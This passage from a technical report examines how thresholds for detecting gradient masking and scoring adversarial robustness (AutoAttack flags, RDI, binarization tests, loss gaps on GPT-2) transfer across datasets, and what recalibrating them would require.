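The 15-point rule flags a model with 60% measured robustness, a typical level for good CIFAR-10 models, once a quarter of that robustness is false. It flags a model with 20% only once three quarters is false. Strong CIFAR-100 models score only 30 to 43%, so a limit tuned on CIFAR-10 will miss more masking there, even if masking is equally common and severe.

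Dividing the gap by the white-box score removes this effect. The unstable model then has a relative gap of 57% and the regular one 0.4%. A relative limit of 25% equals 15 points at a score of 60% and about seven points at 28.7%. The second figure is close to the eight points that Li and colleagues chose for CIFAR-100, though that may well be a coincidence. When scores are very low, a few pictures can change the relative gap a lot.

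Neither version works well at small budgets, because both attacks leave accuracy near its clean value and the gap between them closes whether or not the gradients are masked. Larger budgets tend to make severe masking easier to detect, because the black-box attack keeps improving while the white-box attack does not.

Comparing two separate scores can also hide pictures that only Square Attack breaks. Suppose PGD leaves 45% of pictures correctly classified, Square Attack leaves 52%, and only 40% survive both. The gap is −7 points, so neither rule is triggered, even though 5% of all pictures survive PGD but not Square Attack. RobustBench's flag would catch this, because it counts only the pictures that Square Attack breaks after the gradient-based attacks have finished. This is partly why its limit can be as low as 0.2 points, and it also makes the flag a better measure of what the white-box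 attack missed.

However, the 0.2-point threshold assumes a large test set. On the 5,000 pictures that ImageNet tests often use, 11 extra successes trigger the flag, and with fewer than 500 pictures, one extra success is enough.

### A limit measured in nats

Some testers compare loss instead of accuracy under two attacks. Elimadi (2026) did this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* with GPT-2 Small, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The experiment didn't involve images, but its limit shows how a number can depend on one scale.

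Elimadi trained six versions of the model against attacks that change the list of numbers representing each token, and a seventh with ordinary training. To guard against masking, Elimadi required the average loss under a ten-step attack to be within 0.10 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms) of the loss under a single-step attack. When the loss is 0.10 nats higher, the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. Elimadi doesn't explain why the limit is 0.10.

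| Training attack size | Weight of attacked text in the loss | Gap (nats) | Total rise in loss (nats) | Gap as share of rise | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.907 | 1.642 | 55% | exempt |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.153 | 0.655 | 23% | no |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.556 | 19% | no |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.494 | 18% | yes |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.495 | 16% | yes |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.413 | 14% | yes |
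| 10% | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.362 | 11% | yes |

(Attack sizes are relative to the average length of a token's list of numbers. The shares are calculated from the other columns.)

The model that misses the limit by 0.004 barely differs from the next one down, which passes. The gap also ranks the models almost exactly as total damage does, with 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order on both (τ = 0.90). The ordinary model has the largest gap, and it has no defence to do any masking. Elimadi exempts it for that reason and uses the gap to check only robust candidates. A large gap therefore shows that the single-step attack is too weak for a model, which can happen with or without masking.

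Computing the same losses with base-2 logarithms would make every gap 44% larger, and only two models would pass if the limit stayed at 0.10. That mistake is easy to avoid, but a change in the number of possible answers is harder to correct for. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of 10.8 nats, compared with 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 4.6 for CIFAR-100. A gap of 0.10 is therefore 0.9% of the guessing loss for GPT-2 and 4.3% for CIFAR-10. The limit may not need to scale in proportion to the guessing loss, but there's no good reason to expect 0.10 to suit all three.

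The perturbation budget matters even more. In an ℓ2 attack, a single step follows the gradient at the starting point, but the best direction is usually slightly different because the loss surface curves. For small budgets, the angle between the two directions grows in proportion to the budget, and the loss that the single step misses is roughly the total rise in loss times half the square of the angle (in radians). The rise is also roughly proportional to the budget, so doubling the budget multiplies this gap by about eight. For example, a rise of 1 nat and an angle of 0.4 give a gap of 0.08 nats, which passes the test. Half the budget gives a gap of 0.01 nats, and twice the budget gives about 0.64 nats, six times the limit.

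### Do transformers mask their gradients?

One of Elimadi's failed experiments with GPT-2, a transformer, showed gradient masking or something very close to it. An earlier version of the model, trained from scratch against a single-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 nats under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step attack. The second figure is more than twice the guessing loss, so the model was confidently wrong on much of the attacked text. Any sensible limit on the gap between the two losses would have flagged this model.

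This failure is usually called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to other attacks. The six versions trained against a ten-step attack had gaps of 0.153 nats or less. This suggests that the training attack matters more than whether the model uses attention, although the two experiments also had different starting points, since the six versions began from an already trained GPT-2.

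The earlier comparisons suggest that image transformers don't have unusual gradient masking. AutoAttack's last two attacks added almost nothing on XCiT-S12, and APGD broke every transformer that Mahmood and colleagues tested, so the gradients were usable. But XCiT-S12 is only one well-trained design, and the transformers Mahmood and colleagues tested had no adversarial training. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate for transformers, so a tester would still have to measure one to use a CIFAR-10 warning limit on them.

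### Tests with a known answer

The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues avoids much of this, because it plants an adversarial example in a copy of the network and checks whether the attack finds it. The test keeps the network's original feature layers and uses the tester's own perturbation budget, so it adapts to the dataset, architecture and perturbation size. It also works with any type of attack. A failure shows that the attack was too weak to support the robustness claim, but doesn't prove that the model lacks robustness.

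The test also accounts for logit scale, which makes limits on gradients unreliable. A newly trained final layer could easily produce much larger or smaller logits than the original, and some attacks fail on such logits. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones.

Some parts of the test still depend on the setting. Suppose the tester has to skip 200 of 1,000 pictures because the new layer can't separate their inner and edge copies, and the attack succeeds on 97% of the rest. The score of 0.97 passes the 0.95 cut-off, but the attack has succeeded on only 776 of the 1,000 pictures. When a dataset or network leads to many skipped pictures, the number skipped should be reported with the score. Sampling the inner copies closer to the original picture can make them easier to separate from the edge copies.

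The test result also depends on sample size. If an attack's true success rate is 96%, its measured rate would fall below 95% in about 21% of samples of 100 images and about 5% of samples of 1,000.

The purely random attack probably succeeds less often on larger pictures, so testers should measure its score again on each dataset. If the network is close to linear over such short distances, a random change succeeds only when it points in roughly the same direction as a planted one. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d for pictures with $d$ values, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for a 224-pixel ImageNet picture. A gradient-based attack can still move directly towards the planted example on larger pictures.

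The standard form of the test applies to networks whose last layer is linear, including the usual convolutional networks and vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that if a network classifies by nearest neighbours, the copy used in the test could do the same, but they say the test may be impossible for classifiers built on generative models.

Defences that reject suspicious pictures need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. In the regular version, the detector accepts every planted example, and the attack has to find one without being rejected. But the detector was tuned for a different classification problem from the one in the test and may hardly ever reject anything there, so a weak attack that ignores the detector could pass. The inverted version therefore plants only examples that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one of those.

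The construction needs only a distance measure and a limit on perturbation size, so it should extend to ℓ2 or ℓ1. However, its detection rate of 11 in 13 was measured only on ℓ∞ attacks.

Pintor and colleagues' failure indicators are measured on an ordinary attack and don't require planting anything. Besides the indicators described earlier, one detects "silent success", in which the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless point. This check has no tuned value, so it means the same thing on any dataset. Another indicator detects attacks that work on a substitute network but fail on the real one.

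The two tuned limits are ratios, so they don't depend on the units of the loss. The 1% limit on late progress should carry over fairly well if the number of steps stays the same. The 10% limit on unstable predictions is less likely to carry over, because it divides the change in the loss by the starting loss, which depends on how confident the network is. If the loss is cross-entropy and random noise changes it by 0.05, that is a 47% change when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but a 7% change when the probability is 0.5. Networks tend to be less confident with a hundred classes than with ten, so the same change in the loss might trigger the indicator on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

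Their check with an unlimited budget needs enough steps. An attack with steps of 2/255 needs 128 steps to turn a black pixel white. After ten steps, it can have changed a pixel value by at most 20/255, whatever budget the tester sets, and a genuinely robust network may still classify the images correctly.

### AutoAttack's own warnings

Apart from the flag for Square Attack, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack software warns the user about the features that RobustBench excludes (randomness, zero gradients and optimisation while classifying) and about networks that return probabilities instead of the logits the attacks are designed for. These are mostly yes-or-no checks of how the network works, with no tuned value that could be wrong on another dataset.

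Defences that use randomness show why such a warning matters. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the attack too. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues in which the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attack used correct gradients and enough random draws, and recommends at least 50 draws per picture. If a network gets an attacked picture wrong on 10% of draws, a test with a single draw will make it look robust 90% of the time. With 50 draws, the chance of seeing no mistake is about 0.5%.

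The attacks themselves are less independent of the dataset than the warnings are. AutoAttack's targeted version of the DLR loss, for a wrong class $t$, is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. With fewer than four classes there is no fourth-highest score, and the loss doesn't exist. Someone testing a classifier with two or three classes has to drop this attack or change its loss, and the result is then no longer a standard AutoAttack score. The binarization test runs into the same problem, because its modified networks have only two classes.

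AutoAttack's targeted search tries nine wrong classes. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, or on any dataset with ten classes or fewer, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. The loss of strength is probably small, because the search picks the classes with the highest scores on the unaltered picture, which are usually the easiest to reach. Square Attack, the backup, has the same 5,000 queries for an ImageNet picture as for a CIFAR-10 picture, although the ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values.

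AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even when no warnings appear and the data is familiar. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It targets networks with imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. These gradients aren't zero and may not be unstable, so checks for zero or unstable gradients can miss them.

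## Do scores computed without an attack keep their meaning elsewhere?

An attack-free score uses only the network's response to ordinary images, so masked gradients can't distort it and it is fast to compute. Song, Zuo and colleagues, who proposed the Robustness Difference Index in *RDI*, needed 4.4 seconds per network on average to compute it, against 133 seconds for a PGD attack. But because the score isn't a robust accuracy, researchers have to use other models to work out what a given value means, and the answer may change with the dataset, the architecture or the perturbation budget.

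### How RDI works

Song and colleagues compute the score from unmodified test pictures.

1. Run the pictures through the network and record a feature vector (a list of internal numbers) for each.
2. Group the pictures by the class the network predicts, and average the vectors in each group to get its centre.
3. Average the distance from each picture to its own group's centre, then average over the groups. This is IntraD, the spread within classes.
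4. Average the group centres to get an overall centre. The average distance from the group centres to it is InterD.
5. Combine the two:

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{\mathrm{InterD}-\mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\,\mathrm{IntraD})}.$$

Suppose a network classifies two pictures as cats, with features (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two as dogs, with features (4, 1) and (4, −1). The class centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and every picture is 1 away from its class centre, so IntraD is 1. The overall centre is (2, 0), which is 2 away from each class centre, so InterD is 2 and RDI is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. RDI ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust network.

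Multiplying every feature by 100 leaves RDI unchanged, so it avoids the scale problem that affects limits on gradients. But RDI measures distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. For example, the first pixel value in a dataset might be 0.4 in every cat picture and 0.6 in every dog picture, and a network might output 0 if this value is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The features within each class are identical, so RDI is 1, yet changing the pixel by just over 0.1 flips any answer. If the two pixel values were 0.1 and 0.9, RDI would still be 1, but the attacker would need a change of just over 0.4.

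### Auto-ART's RDI is a different number

Talluri uses the same abbreviation for a score that divides by the distance between class centres, whereas Song and colleagues use the distance to the overall centre. In the cat and dog example, the centres are 4 apart and the spread is 1, so Auto-ART's version gives (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Auto-ART's bands class this as "high", but would class the original formula's 0.5 as "moderate".

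If all class centres are equally far from each other, one can translate the band edges exactly:

| Auto-ART edge | Original RDI, 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.12 |

Converting RDI values to Auto-ART scores gives ordinary networks scores as high as those of some robust models. Song and colleagues' six ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, none of them adversarially trained, have RDI values from 0.39 to 0.49, which Auto-ART's formula converts to about 0.59 to 0.65. Four of Talluri's ten leaderboard models score in the same range, and their robust accuracy is 63 to 66%, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually has close to 0% at 8/255. The six ordinary MNIST networks would all score above 0.7, in the band for high robustness.

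Real class centres aren't equally spaced, but the bands would fail on CIFAR-10 with any spacing. The triangle inequality guarantees that the same features would score at least 0.45 on Auto-ART's formula wherever the centres lie, so none of the six could be "low".

The comparison assumes that both versions use the same features, but they may not. Song and colleagues say they use the penultimate layer, but they also say each vector has as many entries as there are classes, which describes the logits. Auto-ART uses the penultimate layer, which has 640 entries in Talluri's example network. Auto-ART also appears to group pictures by their true label, so a misclassified picture that lies far from the rest of its class adds to that class's spread. Either difference could shift the values, which is another reason not to apply one version's bands to the other.

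Auto-ART's sample size also inflates RDI on datasets with more classes. Talluri computes RDI on 500 pictures, which is 50 per class on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and mostly one or none on ImageNet. A centre calculated from few pictures lies too close to them, so the spread within each class looks too small. If the true score is 0.5, the measured one is about 0.51 with 50 pictures per class and 0.57 with five. With one picture per class it is 1, because a single picture is its own centre.

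### Song and colleagues' experiment

Song and colleagues tested six convolutional networks on each of four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the same six and a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and five other networks on a collection of spoken commands. They compared RDI with accuracy under attack, averaged over four attacks on the image datasets. They published the values without a correlation coefficient, but anyone can calculate Kendall's τ from them:

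| Dataset | Attack budget | RDI | Accuracy under attack | τ for RDI | τ for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.59–0.73 | 21.8–50.3% | 1 | −0.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.39–0.63 | 13.1–34.2% | 1 | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.39–0.49 | 8.9–25.2% | 1 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.12–0.39 | 12.3–21.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.02–0.36 | 8.1–25.4% | 1 | 0.90 |
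| Spoken commands | 0.5 | 0.43–0.63 | 19.3–48.0% | 1 | −0.40 |

RDI ranks all 91 pairs of networks correctly. ROBY, an older score built from similar distances, ranks only 8 of the 15 pairs correctly on CIFAR-10 and 7 of 15 on MNIST, so the details of the formula matter.

The last column shows that clean accuracy ranks the networks as well as RDI on CIFAR-100 and gets one pair wrong on Tiny-ImageNet. RDI adds almost nothing on these two datasets, probably because the budget is so small that accuracy under attack still follows clean accuracy. It adds a lot on the other four, so the evidence is stronger there.

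Some of the perfect agreement must also be luck, because a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 differ by only 0.0035 in RDI on CIFAR-10, and retraining either one could easily reverse their order.

RDI was tested on transformers as well as convolutional networks, so Talluri is wrong to list its validation only on convolutional networks as an open problem. The Tiny-ImageNet test includes a vision transformer, and two of the five speech networks are transformers. The vision transformer has the highest RDI of the seven networks and also the highest accuracy under attack.

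The transformer's accuracy under attack is 25%, but a straight line fitted to the six convolutional networks predicts 16% at its RDI. All six of those networks fall within three points of the line. Talluri proposes a separate mapping from score to robustness for each family, and this result is weak evidence that one may be needed, though a single transformer isn't enough to determine what that mapping should be.

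### How strong were the attacks?

On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 0.1 but only ten steps of 0.0025. If the attack starts from the original image, it can change a pixel value by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget. They don't say whether it starts there or at a random point within the budget.

The answer matters less than one might expect. With a random start, values can end up anywhere in the budget, but most of that movement is noise. If the gradient's signs stay the same, each value moves by 0.023 on average in the direction that raises the loss, about the same as without the random start. (The other image datasets don't have this problem. PGD could cover 0.4 in total on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, more than the budget of 0.3, and exactly 0.01 on the last two.)

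Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled all six CIFAR-10 networks more often than PGD did, by 1.6 to 6.8 points. It also beat PGD on all 12 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by less than two points. Such results have long been a warning sign that the white-box attack, here PGD, is weak.

Dong and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy under an iterative attack at 8/255, less than a third of the 0.1 budget that Song and colleagues state. A strong attack at 0.1 would probably reduce the accuracy of all six of these networks to zero, leaving no ranking for RDI to match. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that RDI agrees with the order in which weak attacks break ordinary networks. It provides little evidence about the order of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, for which Talluri's ten models are better evidence.

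Song and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on all five image datasets, and almost all of these had a higher RDI than the ordinary version of the same network. This supports using RDI to compare two versions of one architecture on one dataset.

### One score for every budget

The budgets in the experiment range from 0.3 to 0.01, and RDI has no ε in its formula. These three networks have the same accuracy under attack:

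| Network | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | MNIST | 0.3 | 21.8% | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-161 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 21.7% | 0.39 |

A band edge at 0.45 would separate the last network from the other two. That is an error if the edge is meant to track accuracy under attack. If it is meant to track the perturbation budget a network can withstand, the last network should get the lowest score, but the score would need a scale in pixels, which it doesn't have. A Fashion-MNIST network with 13.1% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network with 8.9% at 0.1 also have the same RDI of 0.39.

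Even on one dataset, a score that doesn't depend on the perturbation budget can't match the robustness ranking at every budget. Among the five small networks that Risse and colleagues compared, four of the ten pairs are in opposite order at 1/255 and 8/255. Any fixed score misorders each of those four pairs at one of the two budgets, so its average τ over both is at most 0.6.

### What happened with 1,344 networks

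Chance can strongly affect comparisons of only six or ten networks. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings: architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping (ending training before the network overfits). They attacked each network with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The measures they compared did not include RDI.

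Their main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training pictures minus robust accuracy on the test pictures. A pass mark uses a different quantity. In Ding and colleagues' saturation experiments, for instance, the gap on the original pictures was 47 points for the widest network and 5 for the network of width 1. A score that predicts the gap perfectly would separate these two networks sharply, although both pass a 40% mark.

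An appendix repeats the analysis for robust accuracy on the test pictures. These are some of the measures that need no attack:

| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss's gradient with respect to the picture | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Path norm (computed from the squared weights) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Average margin between the top probabilities | 0.24 | −0.14 |
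| Loss on unmodified pictures | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Size of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Inverse margin (high when the least certain answers are very uncertain) | 0.07 | 0.44 |

The best attack-free predictor of robust accuracy orders 72% of pairs correctly (τ = 0.44), compared with 50% for guessing. The measure in the first row is close to what Auto-ART calls FOSC. On Talluri's ten models, smaller gradients went with higher robust accuracy at a τ of 0.78, but here the τ is 0.17. Kim and colleagues measured gradients on training images, which may explain part of the difference, but I think the models explain more of it, because a leaderboard collects networks that people tuned for the same goal.

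Kim and colleagues also compared models that differ in only one setting. The inverse margin has an average τ of 0.71 with robust accuracy when only early stopping differs, and 0.18 when only batch size differs. Results for every measure they tried varied widely around their averages.

A score can track the gap better when a setting such as architecture is held fixed. The product of the sizes of a network's weight layers has a τ of 0.18 with the gap over all networks, and 0.37 among networks of the same architecture. The correlation is weaker over all networks because the product's range differs by architecture. It runs from roughly 50 to 100 for a ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for a WideResNet-28-10, so a threshold of 120 would only separate the two architectures.

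### The check on other datasets

Kim and colleagues then computed the measures for more than 100 RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers. Three attack-free measures stayed correlated with the gap on all three datasets: the loss on unmodified images, the average margin and the input gradient. They highlighted any measure whose τ was at least 0.25 in absolute value on every dataset, which is a low threshold because a τ of 0.25 means only 62.5% of pairs are in the right order. This test compared the measures with the gap, so it doesn't show that any of the three predicts robust accuracy on ImageNet.

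Path norm failed the check even when the dataset stayed the same. Its τ with the gap was 0.35 on Kim and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks but 0.02 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks. Among the CIFAR-100 models, it was 0.09 overall but 0.55 within a single architecture. Changing the set of models can therefore remove a correlation as completely as changing the dataset can.

Later work still treats the question as open. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites these results when it calls a reliable measure of robust generalisation hard to find. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) sets up a related test with corrupted CIFAR-10 images instead of attacks. Besides checking rankings, it uses each measure to select a model before anyone sees the results on the corrupted images, which is closer to how a tester would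 use a score.

### Scores that estimate a distance

Some attack-free scores are measured in units of pixel values. CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, estimates the smallest change that would produce an adversarial example, so a tester can at least compare the estimate with a perturbation budget.

*GREAT Score* (2023) estimates robustness to ℓ2 perturbations over a distribution of images. It samples the images from a generative model and needs only the classifier's predictions on them. The paper reports that its scores agree closely with RobustBench's rankings on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it is one of the few attack-free scores tested on large images. It covers only ℓ2, so it doesn't directly apply to a threshold set at ℓ∞ 8/255.

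A distance averaged over pictures doesn't determine robust accuracy. Suppose an attacker needs a change of 0.5 for every picture with one model, while a second model is already wrong on half the pictures, which count as 0, and needs a change of 1.0 on the rest. The average distance is 0.5 for both models. At a budget of 0.4, the first model has 100% robust accuracy and the second has 50%. At 0.6, the first has 0% and the second still has 50%.

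### Ranking or bands?

The evidence supports using scores computed without an attack to rank models if the models share a dataset and had similar training, and if someone has compared the score with a strong attack at that perturbation size. It doesn't support fixed score bands, even on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks can fall in the same band as models with 65% robust accuracy.

A ranking computed without an attack is still useful for deciding which models to attack. RDI's top three among Talluri's ten models include only two of the three most robust, but its top four include all three. A tester looking for the best model could run AutoAttack on only those four, as long as the AutoAttack results determine the final choice.

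That use depends on nobody optimising the score. Song and colleagues suggest adding RDI to training as a way to improve robustness with little computation. But a network can raise its RDI by packing each class's features more tightly together, as the network that looked at a single pixel did, without moving its decision boundary further from the images. A high RDI would therefore be much weaker evidence of robustness in a network trained to raise it than the same RDI in a network trained for something else.

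## What would recalibration require?

To recalibrate a threshold, a tester sets it again using models from the new setting, then checks it on models not used to set it. Most of the work is collecting the models. Estimating the error rate usefully requires more independent known failures than any of the tests described so far had.

A pass mark that is an absolute requirement, such as 40% robust accuracy, doesn't need recalibrating for a new dataset. The tester only has to measure robust accuracy well. A pass mark meant to show that a model was trained competently has to be recalibrated for each dataset, and so do most warning limits and score bands.

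### The procedure

1. State what the threshold decides and what each kind of error costs.
2. Choose a norm and a perturbation budget that leave the labels valid.
3. Collect reference models for every dataset, architecture family and budget of interest, including known failures.
4. Attack all of them as strongly as possible, to find out which of the original measurements were right.
5. Set the threshold on one part of the collection.
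6. Freeze it.
7. Test it with one dataset, one architecture family or one budget left out at a time.
8. Report false passes and false alarms for each left-out group, with confidence intervals.

The choice between two reasonable limits can depend on how much time each kind of error wastes. Suppose 10% of the models a tester sees mask their gradients. A strict limit catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 20% of sound models, while a lenient one catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. Each false alarm wastes a day on extra attacks. If a missed case wastes 30 days, the strict limit wastes an average of 0.33 days per model and the lenient one 0.645. If a missed case wastes only five days, the averages are 0.205 and 0.145, so the lenient limit is better. It is also better at 30 days if only 2% of models mask their gradients. The best limit can therefore change between datasets even when each limit's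 error rates stay the same.

People have to inspect attacked images to check that a perturbation budget keeps labels valid, because some CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels even at 8/255. If they inspect 299 randomly chosen attacked images and all still fit their original labels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such images don't. The images should come from attacks on the most robust model available, since those attacks seem more likely to change what a person sees.

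Known failures can come from published defences that later attacks broke. Testers can also create failures on any dataset, for example by multiplying a network's logits by 100 or by training it against a single-step attack until it overfits to that attack. A threshold that catches these deliberate failures may still miss unforeseen kinds of gradient masking, so testers should report the detection rate for them separately from the rate for published defences.

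The tester also has to define a failure before seeing the results. For example, a model could count as a failure if the strongest attack lowers its original robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. Otherwise, the tester can easily reclassify an inconvenient failure as a sound model.

A simple way to set a warning limit is to use the highest value among the sound reference models. With $n$ reference models, the chance that the next sound model from the same source exceeds the limit is $1/(n+1)$ on average. That is 9% with ten models and 5% with 19. The calculation only works if the next model comes from the same source, which is in doubt when the dataset changes.

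Closely related models should stay in the same part of the split. Otherwise the test set may contain a 28-layer version of a 70-layer network used to set the threshold, and the test will overstate how well the threshold works on new models.

Setting the threshold on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models and testing it on ImageNet models estimates how well it would work on a new dataset. Randomly splitting the models from all three datasets would only show whether the threshold works on datasets used to set it. If the threshold fails on ImageNet, the tester can set a new one but needs new models to test it.

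### How many models and pictures?

Suppose a limit detects a share $q$ of all failures. The chance that it catches every one of $n$ independent failures is $q^n$. If $q$ is 90%, that chance is 5.2% for 28 failures and 4.7% for 29. So a tester who sees no misses needs 29 known failures to claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 59 sound models for a false-alarm rate under 5%, and errors push both numbers up quickly:

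| Errors in the test | Known failures needed to show 90% detection | Sound models needed to show under 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval is stricter and needs 36 failures and 72 sound models when there are no errors.

A good threshold can easily fail a test that requires it to catch all 29 failures. With a true detection rate of 95%, it has only a 23% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance of confirming that this threshold detects more than 90% of failures, a tester needs nearly 200 failures.

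For comparison, Auto-ART's detection rate is based on 12 masking configurations, of which it missed one, and the binarization test's is based on 13 defences, of which it missed two. Testing a limit separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet would take at least 87 failures and 177 sound models in total. RobustBench's three ℓ∞ lists have only 167 entries between them, and some of those are broken defences. The same models can be regrouped to test architecture families, as long as each family has enough of them.

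The models also have to be independent, because testing ten random seeds of one training recipe provides little evidence about other recipes. A small collection supports only weaker claims. Detecting all of ten failures shows only that the detection rate is at least 74%, and raising no false alarms on ten sound models shows only that the false-alarm rate is at most 26%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frozen limit catches 26 of 29 failures on ImageNet, or 90%, with an exact 95% interval from 73% to 98%. It wrongly flags 5 of 59 sound models, or 8%, with an interval from 3% to 19%. Even with these respectable rates, the first interval is wide enough that the limit could miss a quarter of failures.

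An average over datasets can hide a bad result on one of them. If a threshold catches all 29 failures on CIFAR-10, all 29 on CIFAR-100 and 20 of 29 on ImageNet, it catches 90% overall but only 69% on ImageNet.

Pictures are much easier to come by than models. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a measured score of 40%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3 points on 1,000 pictures and 1 point on 10,000. A tester who wants 95% one-sided confidence that a model's true score is above 40% should require a measured score of about 42.5% on 1,000 pictures, or 40.8% on 10,000. Testing on more pictures makes each model's verdict more reliable, but it doesn't make up for testing too few models, because each model provides only one verdict however many pictures are used.

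### Translating a 40% mark to ImageNet

Testers would save a lot of work if they could calculate the new pass mark from published scores. There are at least three natural ways to do this with the leaderboard figures given earlier.

The ImageNet mark could be set to pass the same share of models as the 40% mark on CIFAR-10. That would make it 30%, since 26 of 30 ImageNet entries pass 30% and 86 of 99 CIFAR-10 entries pass 40%, both 87%. It could instead be set at the same share of the best score. The CIFAR-10 record is 73.71%, and 40% is 54.3% of that, so the ImageNet mark would be 54.3% of the 59.68% record there, or 32.4%. Using the same share of the leader's clean accuracy, which is 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 78.62% on ImageNet, would give 33.6%.

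The next table adds CIFAR-100 and a fourth method, a straight line through recipes that appear on both lists.

| What stays the same | ImageNet mark, 4/255 | CIFAR-100 mark, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models that pass | 30% | below 30% |
| Share of the best robust accuracy | 32.4% | 23.1% |
| Share of the leader's clean accuracy | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Training recipe (straight line) | about 10% | about 18% |

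An ImageNet network with 31% robust accuracy would pass under the first method and fail under the second and third. On CIFAR-100, the second and third methods give thresholds nine points apart, mainly because correct answers are easier to overturn there, and clean accuracy doesn't measure that.

The straight line gives a far lower mark on ImageNet than the other methods. I wouldn't use it as a pass mark, because the line is based on only four recipes, three of them sizes of the same transformer, and 40% is more than nine points below the weakest recipe. But it is the only method that compares the same recipes on both datasets, so the rough agreement among the first three methods on ImageNet isn't evidence that they are right.

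Each method also depends on a choice that has little to do with robustness. The share of models that pass depends on which models are included. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), for example, uses 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench. With only eight models, one more pass raises the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. A threshold tied to the best score changes whenever a new model sets a record.

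A mark tied to clean accuracy depends on which network's clean accuracy is used. The leader's is unusually high, while Ding and colleagues' network, which scored closer to the mark at 43.2%, had 85.4% clean accuracy. Dividing 40% by that figure instead of the leader's raises the ImageNet mark from 33.6% to 36.8%. If each network's mark depends on its own clean accuracy, making a network worse at classifying ordinary pictures lowers the mark it has to meet. With 65% clean accuracy, it would need only 27.8% robust accuracy.

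### Matching attack strength with trained networks

A network that the tester trains for the purpose is a better reference point than a leaderboard. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to compare attacks as different as ℓ∞ changes, artificial fog and snow, for which a budget of 8 means different things.

An attack's adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the best accuracy a model can achieve under that attack after adversarial training against it, so a low ATA means a strong attack. The architecture is fixed for each dataset, with a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation size used in training may differ from the one used in testing if that gives higher accuracy.

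For each type of attack, Kang and colleagues choose six sizes as follows.

1. Find the largest size that hardly lowers the accuracy of a network trained against it. On the ImageNet subset, this means staying within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network achieves on unaltered pictures.
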